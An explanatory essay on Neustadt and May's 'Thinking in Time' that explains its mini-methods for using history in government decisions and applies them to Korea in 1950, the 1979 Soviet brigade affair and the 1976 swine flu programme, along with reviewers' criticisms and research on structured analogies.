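# Thinking in Time: Neustadt and May's Methods for Using History in Decisions

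## What the book is and what it asks decision makers to do

*Thinking in Time* (1986), by the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May, is a manual on using history in government. It is written for officials who have to decide something soon and the staff who prepare papers for them. It offers a few short procedures, which Neustadt and May called mini-methods because busy staff can remember them and apply them at short notice. The mini-methods make people look harder at the history they already use, often without noticing. The book does not teach history or depend on officials reading more of it. Even Harry Truman, as keen an amateur historian as any president, drew the wrong parallel in Korea, in Neustadt and May's account.

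### The authors and their course

Garzon (2023) points out in *Book Review of Thinking Time* that the book follows closely from Neustadt and May's careers. Neustadt had advised Presidents Truman, Kennedy and Johnson, and had written studies of two episodes that the book also discusses: the Skybolt affair of 1962, a quarrel between the United States and Britain over a cancelled missile, and the 1976 campaign to protect Americans from a swine flu epidemic that never came. May taught at Harvard for 55 years and wrote on the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis, which are also cases in the book.

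When the Kennedy School, Harvard's school of public policy, relaunched at the end of the 1960s, its students learned economics, statistics and political science, but no history. According to the school, its dean Graham Allison brought May in during the late 1970s. May and Neustadt then built a course called Uses of History for mid-career professionals, including legislators, ambassadors and military officers. Alex Keyssar, a historian who later taught with May, remembers that the course aimed to keep students from being misled by mistaken analogies and to get them to think about problems over time, since an official's current problem may be a by-product of someone else's earlier solution.

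The course continued long after the book was published, and by the mid-1990s the historian Philip Zelikow had joined as a third teacher. In the course syllabus, *Reasoning from History*, May, Neustadt and Zelikow (1996) had students prepare advice based on history for the 1996–97 presidential transition and listed *Thinking in Time* among the books to buy.

### The habits it sets out to change

Officials use history whether or not anyone advises them to. They mostly use it for advocacy, to argue for a position they already hold, or for comfort, to reassure themselves that a choice is sound. The executives in the Harvard course knew surprisingly little history, according to a November 1986 review in The New York Review of Books, yet they too kept using analogues (past cases treated as a guide to the present) to support decisions they already believed were right. The reviewer gave the example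 of that year's debate over Nicaragua, in which each side chose past cases whose outcomes suited its argument. People who wanted the United States to stay out cited Vietnam, while those who wanted to defeat the Sandinista government cited Grenada and the Dominican Republic, where American intervention had looked simple.

Haste makes this worse. Officials under pressure feel a need to act before they have asked whether they should, or even what the problem is. In 1979 the Carter administration let the discovery of a Soviet army unit in Cuba grow into a crisis that helped to block an arms control treaty. Nobody had asked when the unit arrived, and it had almost certainly been there since 1962.

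May had written thirteen years earlier, in *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973), a study of American foreign policy, that policymakers who resort to an analogy "tend to seize upon the first that comes to mind". They do not look for others or ask how the one they have might mislead them. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles first written for CIA analysts, recommends May's book to all intelligence analysts and adds that, as a consequence, policy tends to lag a generation behind events. In the 1930s American leaders had the First World War in mind and chose isolation, which might have kept the country out of that war but failed to prevent the Second. After 1945 they saw communist aggression as a repeat of Nazi aggression and adopted containment, which might have stopped Hitler.

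The recommendation comes in chapter 4 of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which cites the 1973 book and not *Thinking in Time*. This is probably mostly because Heuer published an earlier version of the chapter in 1981, five years before Neustadt and May's book came out. He revised the chapter later, since it mentions the Gulf War, but he didn't add a reference to the newer book.

Heuer also thought that analysts have time to study a case in detail, while the senior officials they serve face many decisions with little time for each and so rely more on theories, models and analogies that simplify the detail. This is one experienced man's impression, and he offers no figures for it. If he is right, the officials Neustadt and May wrote for are the most exposed to bad analogies and the least able to do the research that would correct them.

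Intelligence agencies later developed their own structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures that make an analyst's reasoning visible so that others can check it. Heuer and Randolph Pherson collected fifty of them in a handbook, and Sheen (2021) reproduces long extracts in *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*. According to the handbook, the term dates to 2005 and the idea goes back to Jack Davis, who taught intelligence analysis in the 1980s. Some of the techniques resemble Neustadt and May's mini-methods. In one, analysts list their working assumptions and question each in turn. In another, experts score past cases from 0 to 10 for their similarity to the present one, and the outcome of the closest case usually becomes the forecast. Neustadt and May compare cases to see the present one more clearly, but they do not use the analogue's outcome as a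 forecast.

### What the book proposes

The preface states three assumptions: that particulars matter, that marginal improvement in performance is worth seeking, and that a little thought can help. The first set Neustadt and May against much of the political science of their day, which focused on building general models. They held that the details of a situation settle whether any general lesson applies to it. In keeping with the second, they expect only to spare officials some mistakes, not to change how they think. The third allows for how little time officials have. The New York Review's critic reckoned that, in a crisis, Neustadt and May could count on no more of an official's time than the television news or morning exercises get.

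Neustadt and May do not claim to have a formal methodology. They offer routines without a theory of decision behind them, and they don't promise that the routines will produce the right answer. This modest claim is easy to accept but hard to test, because if the mini-methods prevented one blunder in twenty, a dozen case studies would not reveal it.

The book reduces the usual way of deciding to six habits and offers roughly one remedy for each. The remedies appear here in the order in which staff would use them.

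| The usual habit | What the book asks for instead |
|---|---|
| Leaping before looking | Known, Unclear, Presumed: list the established facts, the open questions, and the things people are taking for granted |
| Leaning on fuzzy analogies | Likenesses and differences: compare the present with the analogue in two lists before drawing any lesson |
| Ignoring the issue's past | Issue history: tell the dated story of how the problem arose and how the people involved have dealt with it before |
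| Leaving key presumptions alone | Bets and odds, then Alexander's question: ask what people would stake on a presumption, then what new information would change their minds |
| Stereotyping people and organizations | Placement: put public events and the known facts of a person's or organization's past on one time-line, to refine guesses about how they see things |
| Treating a choice as a one-off | Seeing time as a stream: ask what the choice grows out of and where it may lead |

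The first two procedures help officials say what worries them about the situation, and the issue's history helps them say what they want to achieve. They need to know both before it makes sense to test the presumptions behind each option and think about the people whose cooperation it would need. Alongside these steps, officials ask whether an option will work, whether it will last, and what to do if not.

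The last row of the table is a habit of mind more than a procedure, and it gives the book its title. Neustadt and May's model for it is General George Marshall, Truman's secretary of state in the late 1940s. With the Chinese communists close to victory, General Albert Wedemeyer urged Marshall to send several thousand American troops to help Chiang Kai-shek. Marshall limited the aid to money and supplies, and told the Senate that anything more could bring obligations the American public would never knowingly accept. As a young officer in the Philippines, he had seen the consequences of an earlier enthusiasm for empire. He had also served in China, and had watched the public turn against the First World War and later the intervention in Nicaragua in the 1920s. He considered the proposal as part of this longer history, rather than relying on any one episode as an analogue, and asked how Americans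 would feel about it some years later.

### The cases and the evidence

Most of the cases are failures, and Neustadt and May chose mainly ones that the participants came to regret. The failures include the Bay of Pigs landing of 1961, the decision to make Vietnam an American war in 1965, the *Mayaguez* rescue of 1975 (which killed more Americans than it saved), the swine flu scare and several of Carter's misadventures. The book also covers two successes, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the Social Security reform of 1983.

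The book's first case is the Cuban missile crisis, in which President Kennedy got the Soviet missiles out without a war, and it supports much of the book's argument. Kennedy's advisers, a group known as ExComm, began in the usual way, with pressure for an air strike and loose talk of Suez and Pearl Harbor. In Garzon's retelling, they then slowed down, examined their analogies, went into the history of the Cuban issue and questioned their presumptions about the Soviet buildup. Kennedy tried to see the matter as Khrushchev would, based on what Khrushchev had said and done before. The group also considered how the Soviet military behaved as an organization. Because it was so secretive, it seemed unlikely to want Americans boarding its ships, and so might respect a naval quarantine.

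The case is an excellent illustration of the whole method but weaker evidence for it, because the outcome also depended on choices in Moscow that no American procedure controlled. The failures show that bad habits were present when things went wrong, but learning how often the same habits do no harm would require studying a run of ordinary decisions. As evidence that the mini-methods help people at work, Neustadt and May offer reports from their own students. These suggest that some officials found the procedures usable, but they don't show whether the officials' decisions improved, since nobody compared them with officials who had never taken the course.

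Dean Rusk, secretary of state under Kennedy and Johnson, objected that Neustadt and May reasoned backwards, starting from their own conclusions about what officials should have done and then finding fault with the thinking that had led to different decisions. He also thought that written records understate what officials considered.

The book has a fair defence on the first point. Where participants regretted a decision, they considered it a failure themselves, as Neustadt and May do. Neustadt and May also don't always criticize the reasoning because they dislike the result. They support Truman's decision to defend South Korea but criticize the analogies behind it.

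Rusk's second objection is harder to answer. Neustadt and May did go beyond the documents, and the writer Milton Meltzer, who recommended *Thinking in Time* to most libraries, noted how much backstage information they had from top officials. But many of their criticisms concern questions that people failed to ask, and the lack of a record is weak evidence that no one asked them. These criticisms are most secure when a participant confirms the gap, as Carter's secretary of state Cyrus Vance did when he called the Cuban affair a "very costly lapse in memory". They are less secure for meetings in 1950 or 1965 that Neustadt and May had to reconstruct, and Rusk had attended many of the later ones.

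### What reviewers made of it

Reviewers mostly liked the advice but had doubts about the book as scholarship. The critic in The New York Review of Books complained of confusing organization, lapses into jargon and some sentences that are hard to understand. The critic conceded that the advice might sound banal but didn't consider this a serious objection, because most useful advice is banal and each generation of policymakers seems to need it again. The critic also wondered whether officials should have to do more than answer the book's few simple questions.

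Margaret Jane Wyszomirski, a Georgetown University scholar, was more critical in *The Journal of Politics* in 1987. According to Garzon's summary, she argued that others had analysed many of the episodes in greater detail and that Neustadt and May never compared their own cases systematically, which lowers the book's explanatory value for scholars. She acknowledged that its intended readers would care less about this than her colleagues did. Her criticism is fair, and the weaknesses follow from the decision to write a manual. A systematic comparison might also have helped officials with time for only one mini-method by showing which ones matter most. George Heller, who reviewed the book in 1989 for a journal on the history of music education, had few such reservations and thought heads of music programmes could use it too.

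The book's warning against relying on a single analogy has had the widest influence. The Stanford political scientist Alexander L. George credited the book with this warning in his own work on how policymakers learn from past crises. A 2016 Brookings volume describes Neustadt and May's books of the 1970s and 1980s as the anchor of the modern literature on history and policy, and the US Army's chief of staff put *Thinking in Time* on his professional reading list in 2012. The Applied History Project at Harvard's Belfer Center names the book as the foundation it intends to build on. Allison, the dean who had recruited May, has since joined the historian Niall Ferguson in calling for a Council of Historical Advisors in the US government, modelled on the bodies that already advise on economics and national security.

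## How to sort the facts and test an analogy

The first two mini-methods require little more than two sheets of paper. Staff list what is Known, Unclear and Presumed on the first, and likenesses and differences on the second. This order makes them describe the present before they compare it with the past. They define the objective only after completing both sheets.

### Known, Unclear, Presumed

An item belongs under Known only if someone can point to evidence for it, and under Unclear only if the answer would affect the decision. Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, adds that staff should write all three lists from the decision-maker's standpoint. A fact in an agency's files is still unclear to a president who doesn't know it. In the 1979 scare over Soviet troops in Cuba, Carter's staff would have had to list the unit's arrival date under Unclear, and someone might then have looked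 it up.

The Presumed list is the hardest to write, because a presumption that everyone shares looks like a fact. In their Harvard course, May and colleagues had students read the government's papers from the summer of 1965 and pick out the presumptions that President Johnson's Vietnam decisions depended on. They told students to watch for past events that had shaped those presumptions.

In *Thinking in Time*, Neustadt and May call the exercise "nothing but an injunction to get the facts straight before acting". It is also meant to delay the question of what to do until people agree on what the problem is. Army officers do something similar when they separate facts from assumptions at the start of planning.

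Staff then ask what has changed to require a decision now when none was needed last month. The answer helps to define the objective. If people could live with the earlier situation, Neustadt and May write, "one possible objective is to put it back the way it was". The passage appears in *7 Ways You Can Use History Without Fucking Up* (2015), a reader's notes on the book. It adds that an objective ought to relate to whatever is forcing the decision, and that a decision maker who chooses an unrelated objective should at least know it. In Neustadt and May's experience, officials often debate what to do without much thought about why, and drift into aims that have little to do with the problem.

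### Likenesses and differences

By this point someone will have compared the situation to Munich or Vietnam. Staff make two lists for each analogue, including analogues that opponents of a policy are using and those that nobody has said aloud.

Neustadt and May grade analogies by their allure, in a passage reproduced in *ALLURING_ANALOGS* (2015). Some are irresistible, others captivating or merely seductive, and some are like the girl or boy next door, "so familiar that attachment develops unnoticed". This last kind is easy to overlook when listing the analogies that influence a decision. Carter's team, for example, came to Washington believing, as a rule of politics, that a new president can get almost anything done in the first hundred days. Neustadt and May saw this belief as an unrecognized analogy to earlier presidents, whose circumstances had been quite different from Carter's.

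Donato reports that May had a rough test for comparisons. If people could not name at least three likenesses and three differences, they needed to discuss the comparison further. The number is arbitrary, and anyone can reach it with trivial points. Rick Chersicla, a US Army strategist who has recommended the book to military planners, suggests comparing the cases by place, international situation, domestic politics and military threat. This makes it harder to fill the list with three versions of the same point.

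The lists are meant to change how much of the old lesson staff apply to the new case. Anyone who uses an analogy is claiming, usually without saying so, that the differences do not matter. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis* (2025) makes this point about people who compare a territorial settlement in Ukraine with the Munich agreement of 1938. Russia has nuclear weapons, which Nazi Germany did not. One can argue that this difference is unimportant, but that is harder to defend than simply stating that Ukraine is another Munich. Once the differences are written down, staff can ask whether each one would change the apparent lesson of the old case.

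### Korea, June 1950

On 25 June 1950 the North Korean army invaded the South across the 38th parallel, which divided the country. Within a week Truman had reversed course and committed American air, naval and ground forces to stop it. According to The New York Review of Books, the National Security Council, with Truman in the chair, had earlier endorsed the Joint Chiefs' view that Korea was "of little strategic value" and that using American force there would be ill-advised. American officials worried about Soviet aggression mainly in Europe. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) quotes Frank Pace, Truman's secretary of the army, who recalled that a war with Russia as early as 1950 was the last thing any of them could imagine.

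Truman thought at once of the 1930s, when Japan moved into Manchuria, Italy into Ethiopia and Germany into Austria. None of his advisers questioned the comparison. A staff officer could have drawn up lists like the following in an hour that week. The lists here are reconstructed from the history of the case, not taken from the book.

| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean troops have crossed the parallel in strength, and the South Koreans are falling back | Did Moscow order the attack, approve it or merely allow it? | The attack is a coordinated Communist test of American will |
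| Washington and Moscow divided Korea in 1945, and both Korean governments now claim all of it | Is it a diversion before a move somewhere else? | If South Korea falls, Communist leaders will attack countries closer to the United States |
| The Soviet Union tested an atomic device in 1949 | Can South Korea hold out with only air and naval help? | The European allies will lose heart if the United States does nothing |
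| The United States has judged Korea of little strategic value and withdrawn its occupation troops | What will China do if the fighting comes near its border? | Resistance now will prevent a larger war later |

The facts in the second row of the Known column fit the 1930s analogy poorly. According to the Wilson Center's *The Lesson of the Korean War in the Age of "America First"*, Truman's State Department had proposed the joint occupation, and the administration handed the problem to the United Nations in 1947 after failing for nearly two years to agree with the Soviets. Both Korean leaders wanted to unify the country under their own rule. American Heritage's *Miscalculations and blunders by world leaders precipitated the Korean War* describes a series of attacks that the southern government began along the parallel in 1949. The war was therefore partly a civil war over a border that outsiders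 had drawn five years before, though this doesn't excuse the invasion.

The first item under Presumed influenced Truman's decisions the most. He was convinced of it, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Korea and America*, and he was partly right. Soviet documents released after the Cold War show that Stalin approved the attack after Kim Il-sung, the North Korean leader, pressed him for it. But Truman did not have those documents, and approving an ally's war is not the same as starting a worldwide offensive. The difference mattered because Truman soon acted on the belief that such an offensive had begun. He sent four divisions to Europe, tripled the military budget and agreed to German rearmament. There may have been good reasons for each of these steps, but they did not come from the known facts about Korea.

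Between 24 and 26 June, one state had tried to abolish another by force, but Korea had become no more valuable. Washington had been able to live with the situation before the attack, so restoring the 38th parallel was the obvious objective to consider.

The second sheet compares Korea with the three cases Truman had in mind.

| Analogue | Likenesses to Korea | Differences from Korea |
|---|---|---|
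| Manchuria, 1931 | An army seized territory by force; the victim's case went to a world body; the place was far from the powers that might have helped | Japan used its own army, not an ally's; the two sides were separate nations; the League of Nations sent investigators, while the United Nations called for military help within days |
| Ethiopia, 1935 | A stronger army openly invaded; the world body's credibility was at stake; a weak response might encourage others | Italy wanted a colony; the League tried limited sanctions and its members would not fight; the United States had no army nearby, while in 1950 it had one in Japan |
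| Austria, 1938 | The attacker claimed to be uniting one people; the victors of a world war had kept the two parts separate; people feared for the neighbours | The Austrian army did not resist; many Austrians welcomed the Germans; Germany acted for itself, not as the smaller ally of a great power |

In all three of the older cases, a great power did its own fighting. In Korea, a small state attacked, the power thought to be behind it had atomic weapons, and China, where the Communists had just taken power, lay across the northern border. These differences are not reasons to abandon South Korea, but they matter in deciding how far to go once the defence succeeds.

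The likenesses also supported fighting up to the parallel and no further, even for someone who accepted the analogy in full. People who regretted the 1930s thought that the League should have stopped the aggressors, driven them back and restored the earlier borders. Hardly any of them thought it should have gone on to conquer Japan or Italy.

Truman's government did start with that aim. In the autumn, after a landing at Inchon had broken the North Korean advance, it changed the objective from containing North Korea to liberating it from Communist rule, according to a paper published by the National Archives. China had warned that it would fight. When the Americans neared the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, China attacked and drove them back past the parallel. The war ended in 1953, close to where it had begun.

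Neustadt and May suggest that the lists might have dissuaded Truman from invading the North. At the least, in The New York Review's paraphrase, they would have dramatized how far Truman was going beyond what he thought the League should have done, and beyond what he himself had intended a few months earlier. The weaker claim is more believable, because by October the Americans were winning and the Republicans had been accusing Truman of losing China. A list written in June would not have removed the temptation to invade. But it would have put the government's existing limited aim on paper next to the reason for it, so that anyone who wanted a bigger war had to explain what had changed. It would also have reminded people that nobody had settled the question about China.

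### How misuse shows

Staff can also list likenesses and differences carefully and still produce advocacy. In 1965 McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, sent him a nine-page memorandum on whether France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a useful analogy for the American position. Bundy found many differences and almost no likenesses. He wrote that France had fought to keep a colony, while the United States was helping an independent country. France had half a million troops in a major war, while the United States had made a small commitment against guerrillas. The French government was unstable and its war unpopular, while Johnson had just won a landslide election.

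Much of this was a fair description of 1965, but the choice of date for the comparison was a problem. The New York Review's critic points out that Bundy could have compared the United States with the France of 1950 or 1951, before it had committed so many men, and asked whether America in 1968 might come to look like France in 1954, as it did. When one of the two lists is nearly empty, there is reason to ask who wrote them and what they wanted.

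Other signs are that the same analogue turns up in every paper, that a long list of differences precedes a recommendation that would read the same without it, and that a claim about an adversary's intentions appears under Known with no evidence attached. It helps to have someone who dislikes the analogy list the differences and someone who likes it list the likenesses. It also helps to ask whether people agree on the lesson. Johnson thought Korea showed that America should be firm and not fear using force, while George Ball, the undersecretary of state, took it as a warning against long, limited wars.

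Leaders also have a political reason not to question a good analogy. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2030, and the president's response. Some were told that the president had justified the response with a historical analogy, in this case Munich. The policy was the same either way. On average, the share of respondents who thought the president had chosen the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher with an analogy than without one. The analogy also raised positive views of the president's personal qualities by 14.2 points.

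The president in the comparison group gave no justification, so part of the effect may come from giving any decent reason. In the third experiment, the Munich analogy did better than an appeal to the president's gut feeling but no better than citing experts from the Defense and State Departments. Analogies to Vietnam and to the Philippine–American War had no statistically significant effect. These analogies argued against regime change in Iran but did not directly support the limited strike the president chose. The published version, *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026), concludes that analogies are one of many tools leaders can use.

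Real speeches may persuade less than invented ones. *The Effect of Historical Analogies on Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025) tested excerpts from speeches in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, tailored his analogies to each country's history. People in every country reacted emotionally, but support for aiding Ukraine rose only in Israel. Even so, a leader whose analogy is popular gains little in public from a staff paper on its weaknesses.

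### Tests of similar procedures

The closest thing to an experimental test of these lists comes from forecasting research. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Some experts used their unaided judgement. Others listed analogous cases, rated how similar each was to the conflict, and matched each case's outcome to one of the conflict's possible outcomes. An administrator then worked out a forecast from their answers.

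Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance, while experts who used the structured procedure were right 46% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60% among those who could think of two or more analogies and had direct experience of the one they considered closest. Working together did not improve the experts' accuracy.

This gives some support to Neustadt and May's advice to write the comparison down and to look beyond the first analogue. But experts who can recall several relevant cases and have lived through one of them may simply know more about conflicts, which could explain the 60%. Making a novice come up with a second analogue might not have the same effect.

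The support for the book is also indirect, because the task was different. Green and Armstrong scored predictions against what had happened, but Truman had to choose a war aim, which can't be scored that way. In their study, an administrator also drew the final conclusion for the experts, so they could not list everything properly and then go with their favourite anyway, as an official using Neustadt and May's lists still can.

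Evidence from government is thinner. In the RAND report *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce found that the agencies had greatly increased their use of such techniques but made little effort to find out whether they worked. In interviews in 2014, the researchers found no agency that routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of its analysis.

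The few experiments they could cite were already old and gave mixed results. In a study published in 2000, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved analysts' accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in another. In a 2004 experiment, checking the evidence against several competing explanations reduced the tendency to favour confirming evidence, but only among participants with no professional background in intelligence. Other studies found that appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in the view they already held.

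RAND also reviewed a small sample of intelligence publications. The minority that used structured techniques covered a wider range of outcomes than the rest, although their reasoning was not always easy to follow. A wider range is roughly what Neustadt and May hope for. But analysts chose when to use the techniques and may have used them on questions that already seemed open, which could explain the difference.

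### Can a list correct a first impression?

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong gave a reason to doubt this method in *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of the American decisions on Vietnam in 1965. He argued that officials usually adopt an analogy early, rather than after studying the situation, and use it to judge what kind of situation they are in, what is at stake and which options are likely to work. They then interpret new information to fit the analogy and discount what does not fit. In October 1964 Ball wrote a memorandum that gave a good point-by-point account of how South Vietnam differed from South Korea, but officials kept using the Korean analogy.

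If Khong is right, starting by sorting the facts into Known, Unclear and Presumed may not help much either. Someone who already sees Korea as a repeat of Hitler's aggression will put "coordinated Communist test" under Known and feel no need to check it.

The lists can still help when an official favours an analogy, because staff write them and may not share that preference. The missile crisis also shows that officials can change their minds about an analogy. Donato notes that Kennedy's advisers dropped the comparisons with Suez and the Berlin blockade but kept returning to Pearl Harbor. Dean Acheson, who had been Truman's secretary of state, thought the Pearl Harbor analogy was worthless. The argument brought out many differences from the Japanese attack and one likeness, which was that an air strike without warning would be a surprise attack by a great power. This made Kennedy more reluctant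 to order the strike. But his group had several days, several competing analogies and a member willing to attack the leading one, whereas Truman's advisers in 1950 all remembered the same decade and agreed on what it meant. The lists probably work best on analogies that are only seductive and worst on irresistible ones, even though officials need them most for the irresistible ones.

Heuer doubted how much anyone can conclude from even a careful comparison. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* he writes that inference from a single analogous case is probably more prone to error than most other kinds. People see that two situations are alike in some respects and reason as if they were alike in every respect. He thought comparison was most useful for suggesting hypotheses and highlighting differences. It could support a conclusion only after thorough study had confirmed that the two cases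 were comparable. Such study is rarely possible in a week like the last one of June 1950.

Neustadt and May mostly agree with Heuer, but on Korea they go a little further than he would allow, because they draw a war aim from what the League should have done in the 1930s. They could answer that asking what had changed on 25 June leads to the same aim without any analogy.

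## How to check an issue's history, your assumptions and the people involved

Staff next use issue history to trace the trouble back to its start, since asking what changed on the day a crisis began takes them back only to the day before.

### The story before the problem

Issue history starts from a rule that Neustadt and May learned from Avram Goldberg, who ran the New England supermarket chain Stop & Shop. When managers came to him with trouble, according to *Thinking in Time*, he said "tell me the story" instead of asking what the problem was. A manager who names a problem has already made a diagnosis. The story has to cover when the trouble started and what people did about it, and the listener may conclude from it that the problem is something else.

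Staff then put the story on a timeline, beginning with the earliest date that seems significant. They mark the trends and, as *7 Ways You Can Use History Without Fucking Up* advises, look most closely at periods when people were fighting over the policy. Finally they ask a journalist's questions, starting with when, where, what and who, which have factual answers, and leaving how and why until last because they invite theories. Some questions will have no answer, and staff should write that down too.

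The time-line helps officials choose an objective they can reach. If an earlier government sought a concession and failed to get it, staff should find out why before anyone makes it the objective again. The earlier failure doesn't rule out the objective, since the obstacle may be gone.

### The Soviet brigade in Cuba, 1979

In late July 1979 Senator Richard Stone of Florida told President Carter of rumours that Soviet combat troops were in Cuba. Stone thought their presence would violate agreements made after the missile crisis. Satellite photographs confirmed that Soviet units were on the island. Carter had just signed SALT II, an arms control treaty with the Soviet Union, and needed the Senate to ratify it, so he wanted to keep the matter small. Cyrus Vance, his secretary of state, telephoned a few members of Congress so that the news would not surprise them. One was Frank Church, chairman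 of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, whose opponent in a hard re-election fight was calling him soft on the Russians. Church publicly demanded that the brigade leave at once.

A junior official could have started a time-line like this one that week, and the later rows show what happened without it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1962, before the missile crisis | American intelligence files already mention the unit |
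| Autumn 1962 | Kennedy asks Moscow to withdraw its troops from Cuba; Moscow balks and he lets the matter drop |
| 1963–78 | The unit stays, and the intelligence agencies forget about it |
| June 1979 | Carter and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, sign SALT II |
| July–August 1979 | Stone raises the rumours; Church demands that the troops leave |
| Late September 1979 | The agencies conclude that the unit has almost certainly been in Cuba since 1962 |
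| December 1979 | Soviet forces invade Afghanistan, and Carter soon gives up on ratification |

The entry for autumn 1962 refutes Stone's charge. He was right about the troops, but Kennedy had never obtained an agreement to remove them. Even someone who knew nothing about 1962 should have found a different reason for doubt in the June 1979 entry. Moscow wanted the treaty, so it seemed to have little reason to provoke Washington just then. Staff working for Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, told reporters that the Soviets might be testing Carter. But the Soviets had not flaunted the unit, as they would have needed to do for Washington to notice the test.

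The critic in The New York Review of Books says the government missed this because presidents and their aides seldom ask the intelligence agencies historical questions, so the agencies did not have the answers ready. The critic also notes that nobody telephoned Dean Rusk or Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretaries of state and defense, who could have corrected them. When one of Vance's aides finally told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that Washington had simply forgotten about the unit, Dobrynin doubted he could get anyone in the Kremlin to believe it.

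The same critic probably goes too far in thinking the affair killed the treaty. SALT II already had determined opponents in the Senate, and few arms control treaties would have survived the invasion of Afghanistan. Knowing when the troops arrived would not have eased Church's election troubles either. But it would have let Vance say in his first telephone calls that they had been there since Kennedy's time, making a demand for their immediate removal much harder to justify.

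### Odds and bets

Once officials have an objective and some options, they examine the presumptions behind each option. Neustadt and May sort these into "maybes" that further information might settle, "truths" that people hold too firmly to argue about, and "if/then" theories that one thing will lead to another.

To test the maybes and the theories, the official asks each adviser for a probability and then asks what they would bet on it. An adviser who puts the chance of success at nine in ten but would not risk a month's salary at those odds has not yet given an honest estimate. When two advisers give different odds, the official asks each of them why. Their reasons matter more than the numbers because they reveal the evidence or the past case each adviser has in mind.

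An estimate given in words can leave the odds unclear. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy that the CIA's plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The officer who wrote the phrase later said he had meant about three chances in ten.

Experts often refuse to give numbers. Neustadt and May suggest that the official ask the expert to imagine standing alongside at a press conference while the official tells reporters that the odds are one in ten. The official then asks whether that figure would be right and, if the expert says no, tries another.

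### Swine flu and Alexander's question, 1976

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an army training centre in New Jersey, began to fall ill. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, found that he and three others had caught a swine flu virus. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study by Neustadt and Fineberg that the government commissioned afterwards, put the total at one death, thirteen sick men and up to 500 recruits who had caught the virus without falling ill. Searches elsewhere found no human cases except ones that could be traced to pigs.

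Experts believed that a virus similar to the new swine flu had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed some 20 million people worldwide and half a million in the United States. The CDC mentioned 1918 at its first press briefing, and NBC showed old photographs of people in masks. No one under 50 would have antibodies against the new virus. But doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that had killed many of the 1918 victims, and swine flu had been mild when people last caught it in the 1920s.

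The analogue rested on an if/then theory. Leading specialists assumed that if the virus's surface proteins changed so much that earlier infections no longer protected people, a pandemic would always follow. Some also expected pandemics on a schedule. Edwin Kilbourne, one of the most respected of them, warned that the next was due, based on three dates, 1946, 1957 and 1968. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) quotes a newspaper from 2005 that still called the next pandemic due, 37 years after the last one.

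David Sencer, the first of those two, directed the CDC in 1976. On 10 March he chaired a meeting of the committee that advised the agency on vaccines. Kilbourne thought a pandemic very likely. Most of the others later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had put the chance at between 2% and 20%, but none of them gave a figure at the meeting.

Russell Alexander, a professor of public health at the University of Washington, asked what course the disease would have to take for them to stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. Neustadt and May turned this into the general question of what new information would make you change your mind. Here, it might have been news that every case was mild, or that nobody outside Fort Dix had caught the virus. Alexander, a quiet man, did not press the point and got no answer. Some members later recalled only that someone had said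 something about stockpiling.

Sencer and his staff had discussed stockpiling the day before and rejected it, because a vaccine takes two weeks to bring immunity and air travellers could meanwhile spread flu across the country. This was a serious argument, but Sencer, who chaired the committee, never asked its members to test it. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller later wondered whether military logistics officers could get the whole country vaccinated in two to four weeks, but nobody followed that up either.

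The odds then dropped out of the advice as it moved upwards. On 13 March Sencer finished a memorandum in which he called a pandemic a "strong possibility". Manufacturers needed a quick decision so that they could buy the eggs in which they grew vaccine, but Sencer tied that decision to a plan to inoculate 213 million people in three months. On 15 March David Mathews, the secretary of health, asked for the probability, and an aide replied "Unknown". The same day Mathews wrote to the budget director that the 1918 virus would return and was projected to kill a million Americans. Five days earlier, the private odds had been at least four to one against a pandemic of any kind.

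Putting numbers on the odds could have changed the argument. If the committee's range applied separately to the chance of a pandemic and to the chance that it would be as deadly as the one in 1918, the chance of both was between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 25. With Mathews's million deaths, that gives an expected toll of 400 to 40,000, not counting deaths from milder pandemics. Vaccinating all 213 million people would have killed about 100, at the rate that the CDC's advisers calculated afterwards and that nobody could have known in March. On this rough arithmetic, vaccination would not have looked foolish even at long odds, and the argument would have moved to whether it was safe to wait, which was what Alexander was asking.

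President Ford announced the programme on 24 March, and Congress provided $135 million. Vaccinations began on 1 October, after long disputes over who would pay if the vaccine harmed anyone. By mid-December more than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. By then, investigators had found only one further human case that they could not trace directly to pigs.

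In November a doctor in Minnesota had reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that is occasionally fatal. More cases followed. Officials felt that they had to warn people on the consent form but could not do so until they knew the size of the risk, so they suspended the programme on 16 December. By January the advisers estimated that vaccination made the syndrome eleven times more likely, although the risk was still only about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of death 1 in 2 million. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a recent review, gives a similar figure of one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. Officials never resumed mass vaccination, because there was no epidemic to justify even a very small risk.

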